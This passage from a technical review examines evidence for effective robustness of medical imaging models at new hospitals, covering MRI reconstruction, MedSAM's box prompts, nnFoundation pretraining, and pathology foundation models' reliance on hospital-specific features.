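The internal scores match to within 0.001, so the external differences are also differences in effective robustness. Mixed training gained 0.006 over the better single-setting model, closing 40% of the gap between that model and one trained at 3×. The shift is mild, since 3× lies between two settings that the mixed model was trained on.

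The largest experiment trained models on 13 datasets, with 413,000 image slices in total, and tested them on four others. The next table uses a different score, LPIPS, which measures the distance between a reconstruction and the true image in the features of a pretrained network, so lower is better. LPIPS agrees with radiologists' ratings better than SSIM does. On the internal fastMRI tests, the VarNet trained on all 13 datasets scored about the same as the VarNets trained only on fastMRI (0.206 for both on brains, and 0.210 against 0.209 on knees).

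| External data | Better of two fastMRI models | Trained on 13 datasets | Trained on the external source | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-359 brains, side view | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 87% |
| Stanford 2D, various body parts | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 87% |
| NYU knees | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 38% |
| M4Raw GRE brains | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 | 7% |

The gains are all in the same direction, but they close anywhere from almost all of the gap to almost none of it. DISTS, a second score of the same kind, gets slightly worse on the last dataset, rising from 0.174 to 0.179.

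The large gain on CC-359 also overstates the gain to expect at a new hospital. The 13 training datasets include CC-359 scans sliced from above and from the front, and the external test uses scans from the same collection sliced from the side. The model has therefore already been trained on data from the same scanner and project, and only the viewing direction is new. The fastMRI models were not trained on any CC-359 data, so the shift was not the same for the two kinds of model, which is the problem of unequal familiarity that Shi and colleagues describe. M4Raw GRE also has a related dataset in the training data, yet it shows hardly any gain.

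Lin and Heckel argue that the gains arise because a varied training set contains images more similar to the external ones. They used CLIP features to find the most similar training image for each external image, and the average similarity correlated strongly with reconstruction quality. Their explanation agrees with Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, in which weights depart from the line relating internal to external accuracy only if the data contain information about the shift.

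Shifting from brain images without abnormalities to images with them did not reduce reconstruction quality, so there was no room for improvement. Networks trained on 4,500 images without abnormalities reconstructed abnormal regions as well as networks also trained on 2,500 images with abnormalities. For small abnormalities, VarNet scored about 0.948 SSIM in both cases.

Two further results matter for fine-tuning a broadly trained model. In some experiments, external quality peaked after about 15 passes through the data and then fell sharply, while internal quality kept rising slowly. Teney and colleagues found the same pattern within single networks on tissue slides. When the researchers took the model trained on 13 datasets and fine-tuned it on one of the four external sources, it improved on that source and got worse on the other three. Fine-tuning on one hospital's scans can therefore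 undo some of the robustness gained from varied data.

### MedSAM and the boxes around the answer

The best-known claim of robustness in segmentation concerns SAM, a general model that Meta pretrained on 11 million photographs with over a billion outlines. In *On the Out of Distribution Robustness of Foundation Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2023) used a method called MedSAM, which keeps most of SAM fixed and trains its final part on medical images. They compared it with U-Nets and similar networks pretrained on ImageNet, and concluded that MedSAM generalises better to new datasets.

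Their prostate results alone could not establish this. Between two MRI datasets, BMC and RUNMC, MedSAM's intersection over union (IoU) fell from 91.4 to 85.2, and that of a U-Net built on ResNet50 fell from 76.8 to 63.4. IoU is the volume two outlines share divided by the total volume they cover. It is stricter than Dice, and MedSAM's scores correspond to Dice scores of roughly 95 and 92. MedSAM has the smaller drop, but its internal score is almost 15 points higher. A baseline with a plausible slope of 1.1 on the probit scale would pass through both models.

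We can't determine the real slope from the other five networks in the study. On the probit scale, a line through all five predicts that MedSAM will score 98 at RUNMC, which would make its ρ −13 points. Four of the five are U-Nets with internal scores between 76.0 and 77.9, and a line through just those four slopes downwards and predicts a score of 8, which would make MedSAM's ρ +77 points.

Higher internal accuracy cannot explain MedSAM's 15-point external lead over the same U-Net in liver segmentation, because MedSAM was less accurate internally. After training on one set of CT scans (FLARE) and testing on another (LiTS), MedSAM had a Dice score of 92.5 internally and 97.5 externally, while the U-Net had 94.4 internally and 82.3 externally.

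MedSAM, however, had help locating the organ, while the U-Nets received only the scan. SAM needs a prompt that specifies what to outline, so Nguyen and colleagues gave MedSAM a box around the organ. They generated each box from the reference outline, with small random offsets, including for the external test images.

A box of this kind reveals much of the correct segmentation. An ellipse fills π/4, or 78.5%, of the tightest box around it. If the prostate is roughly elliptical in each slice, a program that fills in the box without using the scan would have an IoU of about 78.5, or a little less with the offsets. That is higher than the U-Net's 76.8 on its own hospital's patients. The program would also score the same at every hospital, because the box comes from the external reference outline and moves with it. If the boxes appear only on slices that contain the organ, they also reveal which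 slices those are.

The published scores strongly suggest that the box does this. The next table compares each model's score after training elsewhere with its score after training on the same source as the test data.

| Test data | Trained elsewhere on | MedSAM, same source | MedSAM, elsewhere | U-Net, same source | U-Net, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, RUNMC | BMC | 83.8 | 85.2 | 77.9 | 63.4 |
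| Prostate, RUNMC | BIDMC | 83.8 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 4.4 |
| Prostate, BMC | BIDMC | 91.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 27.1 |
| Liver, LiTS | FLARE | 97.8 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 82.3 |
| Liver, FLARE | LiTS | 92.5 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Retina, FGADR | IDRiD | 58.5 | 44.6 | 49.5 | 13.5 |
| Retina, IDRiD | FGADR | 37.8 | 39.2 | 35.7 | 31.8 |

(Prostate scores are IoU and the others are Dice.)

For prostate and liver segmentation, MedSAM's score depends on the test set and hardly at all on the training set. The U-Net's score of 4.4 means that it mostly failed to find the prostate, an error that a bounding box prevents. A box gives less information when the target is a set of small lesions scattered across the retina, and MedSAM loses 14 points on FGADR when it is trained on a different dataset.

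From LiTS to FLARE, MedSAM falls by 5.6 points and the U-Net by only 0.1, the reverse of the result from FLARE to LiTS. The table also shows that MedSAM scores about five points lower on FLARE than on LiTS whichever dataset it is trained on, which explains the apparent contradiction. Despite the paper's statement that MedSAM is superior in all scenarios, the U-Net beats it on FLARE both internally and externally. Nguyen and colleagues point out that LiTS has 25,660 slices and FLARE has 3,080, which may be why a U-Net trained on LiTS does so well on FLARE.

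Some of MedSAM's lead may still come from pretraining. A fair test would give every network the same boxes, or give MedSAM boxes from a detector trained at the internal hospital. If radiologists will draw the boxes in practice, MedSAM's scores are relevant, but they measure the combined performance of the radiologist and the model.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether internal scores predict external ones. They varied training settings such as the learning rate and number of epochs, and calculated a correlation for each kind of model. They describe the coefficients as relatively low and conclude that internal accuracy is not a useful indicator in medical segmentation. They propose instead an extra network that estimates how uncertain each outline is. Its estimates tracked external performance in three prostate tests.

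Their evidence against the line is weak. It covers two of the paper's ten transfers, both trained on BMC, and the external datasets (BIDMC and a Hong Kong hospital) have 12 patients each. Unless a dataset came with its own split, only a fifth of its patients were used for testing, which would be two or three people. Changing the settings of one network also produces a narrow range of internal scores, which lowers any correlation. A correlation from a handful of settings is imprecise too. With ten settings, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.95.

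The main results give better evidence of trouble. Over three training runs on BMC, the standard deviation of the U-Net's IoU was 0.5 points internally and 16.5 points at BIDMC. This is the vertical band of an underspecified model, although having so few test patients would exaggerate the spread.

*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) avoids both the box prompts and the difference in internal accuracy. It compared U-Nets trained from scratch with an adapted DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on web images that takes no prompt. The U-Net matched DINOv2's internal accuracy with about a third of the parameters, but DINOv2 had the higher Dice score on all eight external datasets, which include skin, bowel and breast images. A higher external score at equal internal accuracy is effective robustness. Such a consistent advantage is unlikely to be chance, even though datasets of the same body part are not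 independent.

The advantage is modest for any one patient. DINOv2 had the higher Dice score on 55% to 62% of external images, and every model still failed badly on some images. DINOv2's lead also didn't hold for the score that measures the finest boundary detail. DINOv2 and the U-Net differ in design as well as pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining accounts for the whole benefit.

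### nnFoundation and the share of accuracy retained

Harsy and colleagues come closest to separating the two, because they trained the same designs with and without pretraining. They pretrained their nnFoundation models, a convolutional network (CNN) and a transformer, by hiding 75% to 80% of each scan and training the network to fill in the missing parts. They then fine-tuned the models on seven segmentation tasks and tested them on scans from other hospitals, datasets or countries. Three of the tasks involve the heart, and the other four involve brain tumours, the pancreas, the spine and bladder cancer.

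These are the averages over the seven pairs, with two other medical foundation models for comparison. Merlin was trained on CT scans and their reports, and CURIA on individual CT and MRI slices.

| Model | Internal Dice | External Dice | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, pretrained | 0.849 | 0.749 | 88.2% |
| CNN, from scratch | 0.824 | 0.704 | 85.4% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.822 | 0.727 | 88.5% |
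| Transformer, from scratch | 0.655 | 0.512 | 78.2% |
| Merlin | 0.829 | 0.705 | 85.1% |
| CURIA | 0.737 | 0.627 | 85.1% |

The figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the pretrained CNN's internal score as 84.4 points and the shares retained by the two CNNs as 88.8% and 87.4%, a difference half as large as in the appendix. The results for individual pairs fit the appendix figures better.

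Harsy and colleagues measure robustness by the share retained, which is external Dice divided by internal Dice, the same ratio as in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* For a model with internal accuracy x on a baseline line with slope a and intercept b,

share retained = (a·x + b) / x = a + b/x.

If b is negative, more accurate models retain a larger share of their internal accuracy, even though their ρ is zero. Most lines that are steeper than the diagonal and meet it near a perfect score have a negative b.

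Merlin and CURIA both retain 85.1% of their internal score on external data, but they differ in effective robustness (ρ). A line through the three models without pretraining (the CNN and transformer in the table, and a standard nnU-Net that scores 0.827 internally and 0.700 externally) has a slope of 1.11 and an intercept of −0.22. It predicts external scores of 0.706 for Merlin and 0.603 for CURIA, which gives Merlin a ρ of about zero and CURIA a ρ of +0.024. CURIA's ρ is higher because its internal score is lower than Merlin's, and the line predicts that models with lower internal scores retain a smaller share.

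Measured against the same line, the pretrained CNN has a ρ of +0.021 and the pretrained transformer +0.029. These values are fragile because two of the three baseline models are nearly identical, so the slope depends on the transformer trained from scratch, which almost completely failed on bladder cancer. A line through the seven other medical foundation models in the study has a similar slope (1.10) and gives larger values of +0.044 and +0.052, but its R² is only 0.49, and the 95% margin for a new model is more than ±0.11.

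The pretrained transformer and the CNN trained from scratch can be compared without fitting a line because their internal scores are nearly equal, at 0.822 and 0.824. The transformer scores 0.023 higher externally, which, taken at face value, is an effective robustness of about +0.02 relative to the CNN.

Scores on individual tasks can differ even when the averages are equal. The next table gives internal and then external Dice for the five pairs with the most complete results.

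| Pair | CNN, pretrained | CNN, from scratch | Transformer, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI, new centre | 0.882, 0.833 | 0.876, 0.796 | 0.848, 0.823 |
| Heart MRI, new dataset | 0.882, 0.825 | 0.876, 0.803 | 0.848, 0.779 |
| Whole heart, CT and MRI | about 0.89, 0.772 | 0.885, 0.696 | 0.898, 0.807 |
| Pancreas MRI | 0.821, 0.793 | 0.822, 0.783 | 0.826, 0.791 |
| Spine CT | 0.918, 0.772 | 0.862, 0.660 | 0.907, 0.758 |

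The transformer's lead over the CNN trained from scratch comes from the whole-heart and spine pairs, where it was ahead by 0.111 and 0.098. It was also more accurate internally on the spine, so part of that lead is expected. The averages imply that it was behind by about 0.06 on brain tumours and bladder cancer together. Because the differences vary so much between pairs, the average lead of 0.023 has a 95% margin of at least ±0.05, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The change from a CNN to a transformer could also produce a difference of this size without pretraining.

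Comparing the two CNNs removes the second problem. Pretraining raised Dice by an average of 0.025 internally and 0.045 externally (95% interval 0.021 to 0.074). The external gain is relative robustness (τ), and it partly reflects the higher internal score. The interval for the difference in the share retained is −0.007 to 0.056, which includes zero, so by the researchers' own rule the pretrained CNN has no established advantage on their chosen measure of robustness.

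The individual pairs are more informative. In the first four rows of the table, the two CNNs differ in internal accuracy by about 0.01 or less, but the pretrained one has higher external accuracy by 0.037, 0.022, 0.076 and 0.010. With a slope of 1.1, higher internal accuracy accounts for only about 0.005 of the average external gain of 0.036. Both CNNs have the same design and neither received a prompt, so this is the best evidence among the segmentation studies here that medical pretraining improves effective robustness.

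The evidence is still limited. The four gains vary so much that their average has a 95% margin of about ±0.04, and the two heart MRI rows share the same fine-tuned models. The published intervals come from resampling patients, so they don't include the variation between training runs, which was large for the U-Net on prostates.

Two choices in the study may also favour the pretrained models. All seven tests used 150 epochs of fine-tuning instead of the usual 1,000. Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained networks are most robust partway through fine-tuning, so the full schedule might shrink the gain. Harsy and colleagues removed exact copies of the test scans from the pretraining data, but that data came from 125 sources and may well still include other scans from the same hospitals or scanner models. In that case, the pretrained CNN would have trained on more scans like the external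 ones than the CNN trained from scratch, and better accuracy on those sources could explain its lead.

In a separate experiment that the paper calls external validation, partner institutions tested the pretrained CNN on 28 datasets of their own. The partners first fine-tuned the model on their local data, so this report counts the results as internal. Pretraining raised the average Dice score by 0.042 when the partners used a tenth of their training data, and by 0.011 when they used all of it. That gain could help a hospital with few labelled scans, but the experiment did not test how the model would perform at a hospital that supplied no training data.

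## Testing whether a pretrained model still relies on hospital-specific features

Effective robustness (ρ) measures how far a model is above the baseline but doesn't explain why. In the study by Harsy and colleagues, the pretrained CNN did better on outside scans than the same network trained from scratch, even where their internal accuracies were nearly equal. Its features may be less sensitive to differences between hospitals, in which case the advantage should recur at the next hospital. Or it may have done better only because of which outside hospitals were tested, in which case the advantage may not recur.

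The earlier classifier, which gives cell shape a weight of 1 and stain colour a weight of w, has an internal accuracy of 93.3% at both w = 0 and w = 0.75, because at the higher weight the noise that colour adds cancels the information it provides. At an outside hospital, either version can be more accurate than the other.

| Link between colour and diagnosis at the outside hospital | Ignores colour (w = 0) | Uses colour (w = 0.75) |
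|---|---|---|
| Twice as strong as in training | 93.3% | 96.4% |
| Same as in training | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| None | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| Reversed | 93.3% | 81.6% |

If the first classifier is on the baseline, the second has a ρ of +3.1 points at one hospital and −11.7 at another. Researchers who tested only at the first hospital would conclude that the colour-dependent classifier is robust.

Researchers can look for this dependence in a model's features, the numbers it computes from an image before making a diagnosis. Most of this work is in pathology, where laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners.

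### Predicting the hospital from the features

The simplest test is to train a small classifier to predict the hospital from the features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) did this for ten pathology foundation models, using 2,000 tissue patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. The classifier predicted the correct centre for 93% to 99% of patches, depending on the model. With features from Phikon-v2, accuracy was 99% for the centre and 83% for the cancer type.

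These figures may be somewhat high. Each slide supplied ten patches, and the paper doesn't report whether all ten were kept in the same cross-validation fold. If they were split across folds, the classifier could have recognised the slide instead of the hospital.

An eleventh model, which its developers trained for robustness on a small dataset of one tissue, scored only 69% on predicting the centre, but also only 49% on predicting the cancer type. Features that carry little information of any kind also carry little about the hospital, so a low score for the centre is not by itself a good sign.

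De Jong and colleagues also found that the hospital affects classification errors. They classified each patch by a vote among the patches with the most similar features, then examined cases where breast cancer was mistaken for colon cancer or the reverse. If the features were independent of the hospital, a fifth of the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer would come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours.

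Still, a classifier may give no weight to hospital information that its features contain. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, compared seven models on prostate biopsies, using one slide from each of nine patients. HistoEncoder's features identified the slide most reliably (90.3%, where guessing gives 11.1%), yet HistoEncoder was also the most accurate at grading patches from a slide left out of training (59.7%). Virchow2's features identified the slide less reliably (81.0%), but its grading accuracy on a new slide was only 47.2%. The sample is very small, and all nine slides came from one hospital, so the experiment concerns differences between slides rather than between hospitals.

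### Two robustness indices with the same name

De Jong and colleagues' robustness index compares the influence of the cancer type with that of the hospital. For each patch, it takes the 50 patches with the most similar features and sorts them by whether they share the cancer type and whether they share the hospital. Suppose the counts for one patch are:

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
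| Same cancer type | 30 | 6 |
| Other cancer type | 10 | 4 |

The index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Here that is 36/40, or 0.90. The real index sums both counts over all patches before dividing. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow had 0.93, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A model whose features grouped the cancer types perfectly and ignored the hospital would score about 4 on this dataset, because a quarter of its neighbours would share the hospital by chance.

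The 30 neighbours that share both properties count on both sides of the division and pull the result towards 1. Kömen and colleagues removed them in a later index, also called the robustness index, which is part of their PathoROB benchmark. It leaves out patches from the same slide and keeps only the two informative groups. Write b for the neighbours with the same tissue but another hospital, and c for those with other tissue but the same hospital. The index is

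b / (b + c),

again with the counts added up over all patches. In the example it is 6/16, or 0.375. It runs from 0 to 1, and for the same set of neighbours it exceeds 0.5 exactly when the older index exceeds 1, since both require b to be larger than c.

According to Ebbert and Della Corte, Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models and found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the size of the training data. These figures predate the 2026 journal version. With 20 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.36 to 0.87. More training data may also make a model more accurate in general, and the correlation doesn't separate that effect from a gain in robustness.

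Pretraining on many slides is not enough to stop a model from relying on hospital-specific features. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, calculated the PathoROB index for 20 models on three datasets. On lymph node tissue, Hibou-L scored 0.013 after pretraining on over a million slides, while CONCH scored 0.662 after image pretraining on about 21,000 slides and further training on a separate set of captioned images.

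An index value also means little without its dataset. UNI scored 0.11 on lymph nodes, 0.67 on four cancer types from TCGA and 0.88 on tissue from the oesophagus. Part of the problem on lymph nodes is that the index used only the 11 nearest neighbours, while the first informative neighbour typically ranked about 149th. As a result, between 54% and 90% of the patches contributed nothing to the index, and which patches these were depended on the model.

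Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, propose a measure that needs no diagnoses. They average each slide's features, compress the averages to two dimensions, and measure how cleanly the slides separate by hospital. A score of 0 means the hospitals overlap and 1 means they are fully separate. Scores for eight models ranged from 0.028 (KEEP) to 0.686 (PLIP) and had an absolute correlation of 0.89 with the robustness index.

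Meseguer and colleagues plotted this score against accuracy, and models with less separation between hospitals tended to be more accurate (R² of 0.43 with one type of classifier and 0.35 with another). This is internal accuracy, because they measured it by cross-validation on pooled slides from both hospitals. With eight models, neither relation is distinguishable from chance. If the relation is real, a good score partly reflects a model's general quality.

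### A margin for each patch

Grisi and colleagues replace the count with a distance. For each patch, they find the five nearest patches with the same tissue from another hospital and call their average distance D₁. They do the same for the five nearest patches with other tissue from the same hospital, which gives D₂. The margin, which they call CRoMa, is

(D₂ − D₁) / (D₂ + D₁).

The margin lies between −1 and 1. A positive margin means that the patch is closer to the same tissue at another hospital (distance D₁) than to different tissue at its own (distance D₂). At a margin of 0.20, D₂ is 1.5 times D₁. Each model's overall score is the median margin across all patches.

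On lymph nodes, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and 13 of the 20 medians were positive. Even so, 13% of patches for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH had a margin of zero or below.

CONCH and Hibou-L had the same internal accuracy, 97%, at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue by a vote among nearest neighbours, but their margins were at opposite ends of the range. The vote succeeds for both models because most of a patch's closest neighbours share its tissue and its hospital. It doesn't test how the models would perform at a new hospital, where those neighbours would be missing. Across the 20 models, the margin correlated more strongly with accuracy at predicting the hospital (rank correlation −0.94) than with tissue accuracy (0.56).

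Grisi and colleagues also used the margin to examine a model that one dataset seemed to favour. Midnight-12k, pretrained only on TCGA slides, had a margin of 0.40 on the TCGA cancer types, compared with 0.16 for the next best model, but ranked seventh on lymph nodes. They therefore compared oesophagus patches from TCGA with patches from three other sources. For Midnight-12k, the ratio D₂/D₁ was 2.5 times as high on the TCGA patches. The median factor was 1.36 for the nine models with TCGA data in their pretraining and 1.26 for the rest.

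So the TCGA patches are somewhat easier for every model, and Midnight-12k benefits much more than the others. But it still had the largest margin on the other three sources (0.60, against 0.44 for CONCH), so the overlap with its pretraining data widened its lead but didn't create it. Phikon was also pretrained only on TCGA and gained only a factor of 1.35, so overlap doesn't always help this much.

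### Tying the hospital to the diagnosis

A more direct test makes the hospital predictive of the diagnosis in the training data and measures how much this harms the classifier's performance. Grisi and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on each model's frozen features, using a procedure from PathoROB. They started with training data in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, then strengthened the association in steps. They measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. With two hospitals and two diagnoses, V = 1 means that every tumour patch comes from one hospital and every normal patch from the other. The researchers kept the number of patches from each hospital and with each diagnosis the same throughout.

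The test patches had no such link. A classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital would therefore lose accuracy. If a(V) is its accuracy after training at a given V, the scaled loss is

g(V) = [a(V) − a(0)] / [a(0) − chance],

which Grisi and colleagues average over V from 0 to 1. The scaling matters for weak models. In a task with two classes, falling from 60% to 50% and falling from 95% to 79.2% both remove a sixth of the starting accuracy. But the first fall removes everything the model had learned (g = −1), and the second removes about a third (g = −0.35).

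Models with larger margins lost less. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the median margin and the averaged g. A positive value means that models with larger margins tended to lose less.

| Tissue | Tested at hospitals in the training data | Tested at unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Four cancer types (TCGA) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Oesophagus | 0.93 | 0.77 |

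The correlations at known hospitals are partly by construction, because the margin and the loss were computed from the same patches for the first two datasets. The oesophagus experiment used a different selection of patches for each and still found a correlation of 0.93. The correlation is weaker at unseen hospitals, as expected, because accuracy there also depends on everything else that is new. The PathoROB index predicted the loss about as well as the margin did, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.84 on the oesophagus data. The margin's advantage is that it identifies vulnerable patches.

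Models with larger margins also tend to recognise tissue better, and the published figures allow a rough check of whether this explains the correlation. On the oesophagus data, the margin has a rank correlation of about 0.70 with tissue accuracy. The paper doesn't report how tissue accuracy relates to the loss, but whatever the relation, adjusting for tissue accuracy would leave a partial correlation of at least 0.86 at known hospitals and 0.45 at unseen ones. Tissue accuracy therefore can't explain the result at known hospitals. At unseen hospitals, a partial correlation of 0.45 is about what chance could produce with 20 models.

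Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a similar experiment on whole slides, with six models and four datasets. Accuracy again fell as the link grew stronger, so combining thousands of patches into one diagnosis doesn't average out the hospital's influence. Their summary score, the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, mixes accuracy with robustness. A model that stays at 80% throughout gets the same score as one that falls steadily from 95% to 65%.

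KEEP was one of the two models whose features were least influenced by the hospital, but it had the lowest score of the six on lymph nodes with the more successful of the two methods for combining patches. It scored 54.8, where 50 is guessing, so it may have been poor at the task even without a misleading link. It is unclear from the score whether this or reliance on the hospital explains the result.

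Carretero and colleagues also tried to remove the hospital's influence with ComBat, a statistical correction that gives each hospital's features the same average and spread. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons. When one hospital supplies most of the cancers, the difference between hospitals is partly a difference between cancer and other tissue, so correcting for the hospital may also remove information about cancer.

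Changing the model itself through additional training worked better in Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. It raised the PathoROB index of all ten models tested, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Before the training, Phikon-v2's features for lymph node tissue clustered by hospital and not at all by the presence of cancer. Afterwards the reverse was true, although none of the five hospitals had supplied training data for this step.

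All ten models also improved their overall rank on three performance benchmarks. Filiot and colleagues report this as a 43% gain in performance, but they calculated that figure from ranks. The average score on one of the benchmarks, Patho-Bench, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Because the index and performance both rose, these results can't show whether the models would do better at a new hospital than their internal accuracy predicts.

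### Planted confounders in X-rays and CT

In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared ImageNet pretraining with RadImageNet pretraining by planting spurious features, or confounders, in chest X-rays and CT scans. One was a small tag in the corner of the image. Two others were invisible to the eye. These were slight smoothing, like that from scanner software, and slight noise, like that in a low-dose scan. For a more natural confounder, they selected X-rays so that women were more likely than men to have the disease.

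The researchers added the confounder to between 0% and 100% of the diseased cases in the training data, then tested each model on two test sets. The ordinary test set had the same link between the confounder and disease as the training data. In the second, every healthy case had the confounder instead.

On the ordinary test, the two kinds of pretraining gave similar AUCs, which rose as the link grew stronger. On the reversed test, AUCs fell as the link grew stronger, and they fell lower with ImageNet pretraining. With the tag in CT scans, the ImageNet model's AUC fell from 0.84 with no link to 0.02 with a complete link, while the RadImageNet model's fell to 0.22. An AUC of 0.02 means that the model almost always gave a tagged healthy scan a higher score than an untagged diseased one. With smoothing, the ImageNet model's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 and the RadImageNet model's from 0.83 to 0.60.

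As in the two-classifier example, a real network can reach the same AUC on the ordinary test by using either the lung or the tag. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pretraining makes networks rely more on the tag because letters help to identify some everyday objects, such as keyboards, whereas letters in RadImageNet are not associated with any particular diagnosis.

Medical pretraining helped in some tests but not others. The ImageNet and RadImageNet models relied on noise in X-rays to a similar extent, possibly because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. The RadImageNet model was more robust to noise in CT scans, which RadImageNet does contain. For patient sex, the gap between the two models averaged only 0.12. In the X-ray test for lung masses, a model trained from scratch classified every image as healthy, which made it seem immune. In the CT test, which had equal numbers of healthy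 and diseased cases, its performance fell about as much as the ImageNet model's.

The training sets were small, with 248 X-rays and 500 CT images for lung masses, which makes models more likely to learn shortcuts. The RadImageNet models also trained for about twice as many epochs on average (141 against 72), so the pretraining images were not the only difference. The reversed test is probably harsher than conditions at any real hospital, and the study had no external test set. The experiment therefore shows which models can rely on shortcuts, but not how much accuracy they would lose at other hospitals.

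### Comparing these measures with effective robustness

None of these measures subtracts the external accuracy that internal accuracy predicts, though some control for accuracy in other ways.

| Measure | Does it control for internal accuracy? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting the hospital | No, and weak features score well |
| Robustness index, either version | No, and better separation of tissues raises it |
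| Margin | No, for the same reason |
| Scaled loss as hospital and diagnosis become linked | Partly: it divides by the model's own accuracy before the link, measured on the same test set |
| Area under the accuracy curve | No, it adds accuracy and robustness together |
| AUC with the confounder reversed | Partly, when the models compared have similar internal AUCs |

No study appears to have plotted any of these measures against effective robustness. The closest is *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, in which Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) compared AUC under reference staining with robustness to simulated changes in staining. The association was weak, which suggests the two are largely separate properties. But the changes were simulated, and on everyday photographs, robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor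 of robustness to natural ones.

Performance losses measured at new hospitals roughly agree with the feature tests. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compared ten models on patches from unfamiliar centres and scanners. Virchow2 and UNI2-h held up best at classifying tissue, while Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 lost the most. On lymph nodes, Grisi and colleagues' margin ranks Virchow2 joint first, Phikon-v2 third from last and Hibou-L last, but UNI2-h only tenth of 20. However, the losses are not distances from a baseline line, so the agreement could partly reflect differences in internal accuracy.

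Grisi and colleagues' experiment provides most of the data needed for a proper comparison. It measures the accuracy of each of the 20 models at known and unseen hospitals when hospital and diagnosis are unrelated in the training data. A line fitted to 19 of the models would give the expected external accuracy of the twentieth, and repeating this for each model would give 20 values of ρ to plot against the margins. A model above the line with a clearly negative margin may have been tested at a hospital that happens to suit it, and testing it at another hospital could check this. The same plot for MRI could show whether networks that rose above the line after training on varied scanners had also stopped encoding which scanner was used.

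With 20 models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance. The lymph node data may not allow the calculation, because internal accuracy hardly predicted external accuracy in the related Camelyon17-WILDS benchmark. The cancer-type and oesophagus data are better places to start, provided the plot marks the models pretrained on TCGA slides.
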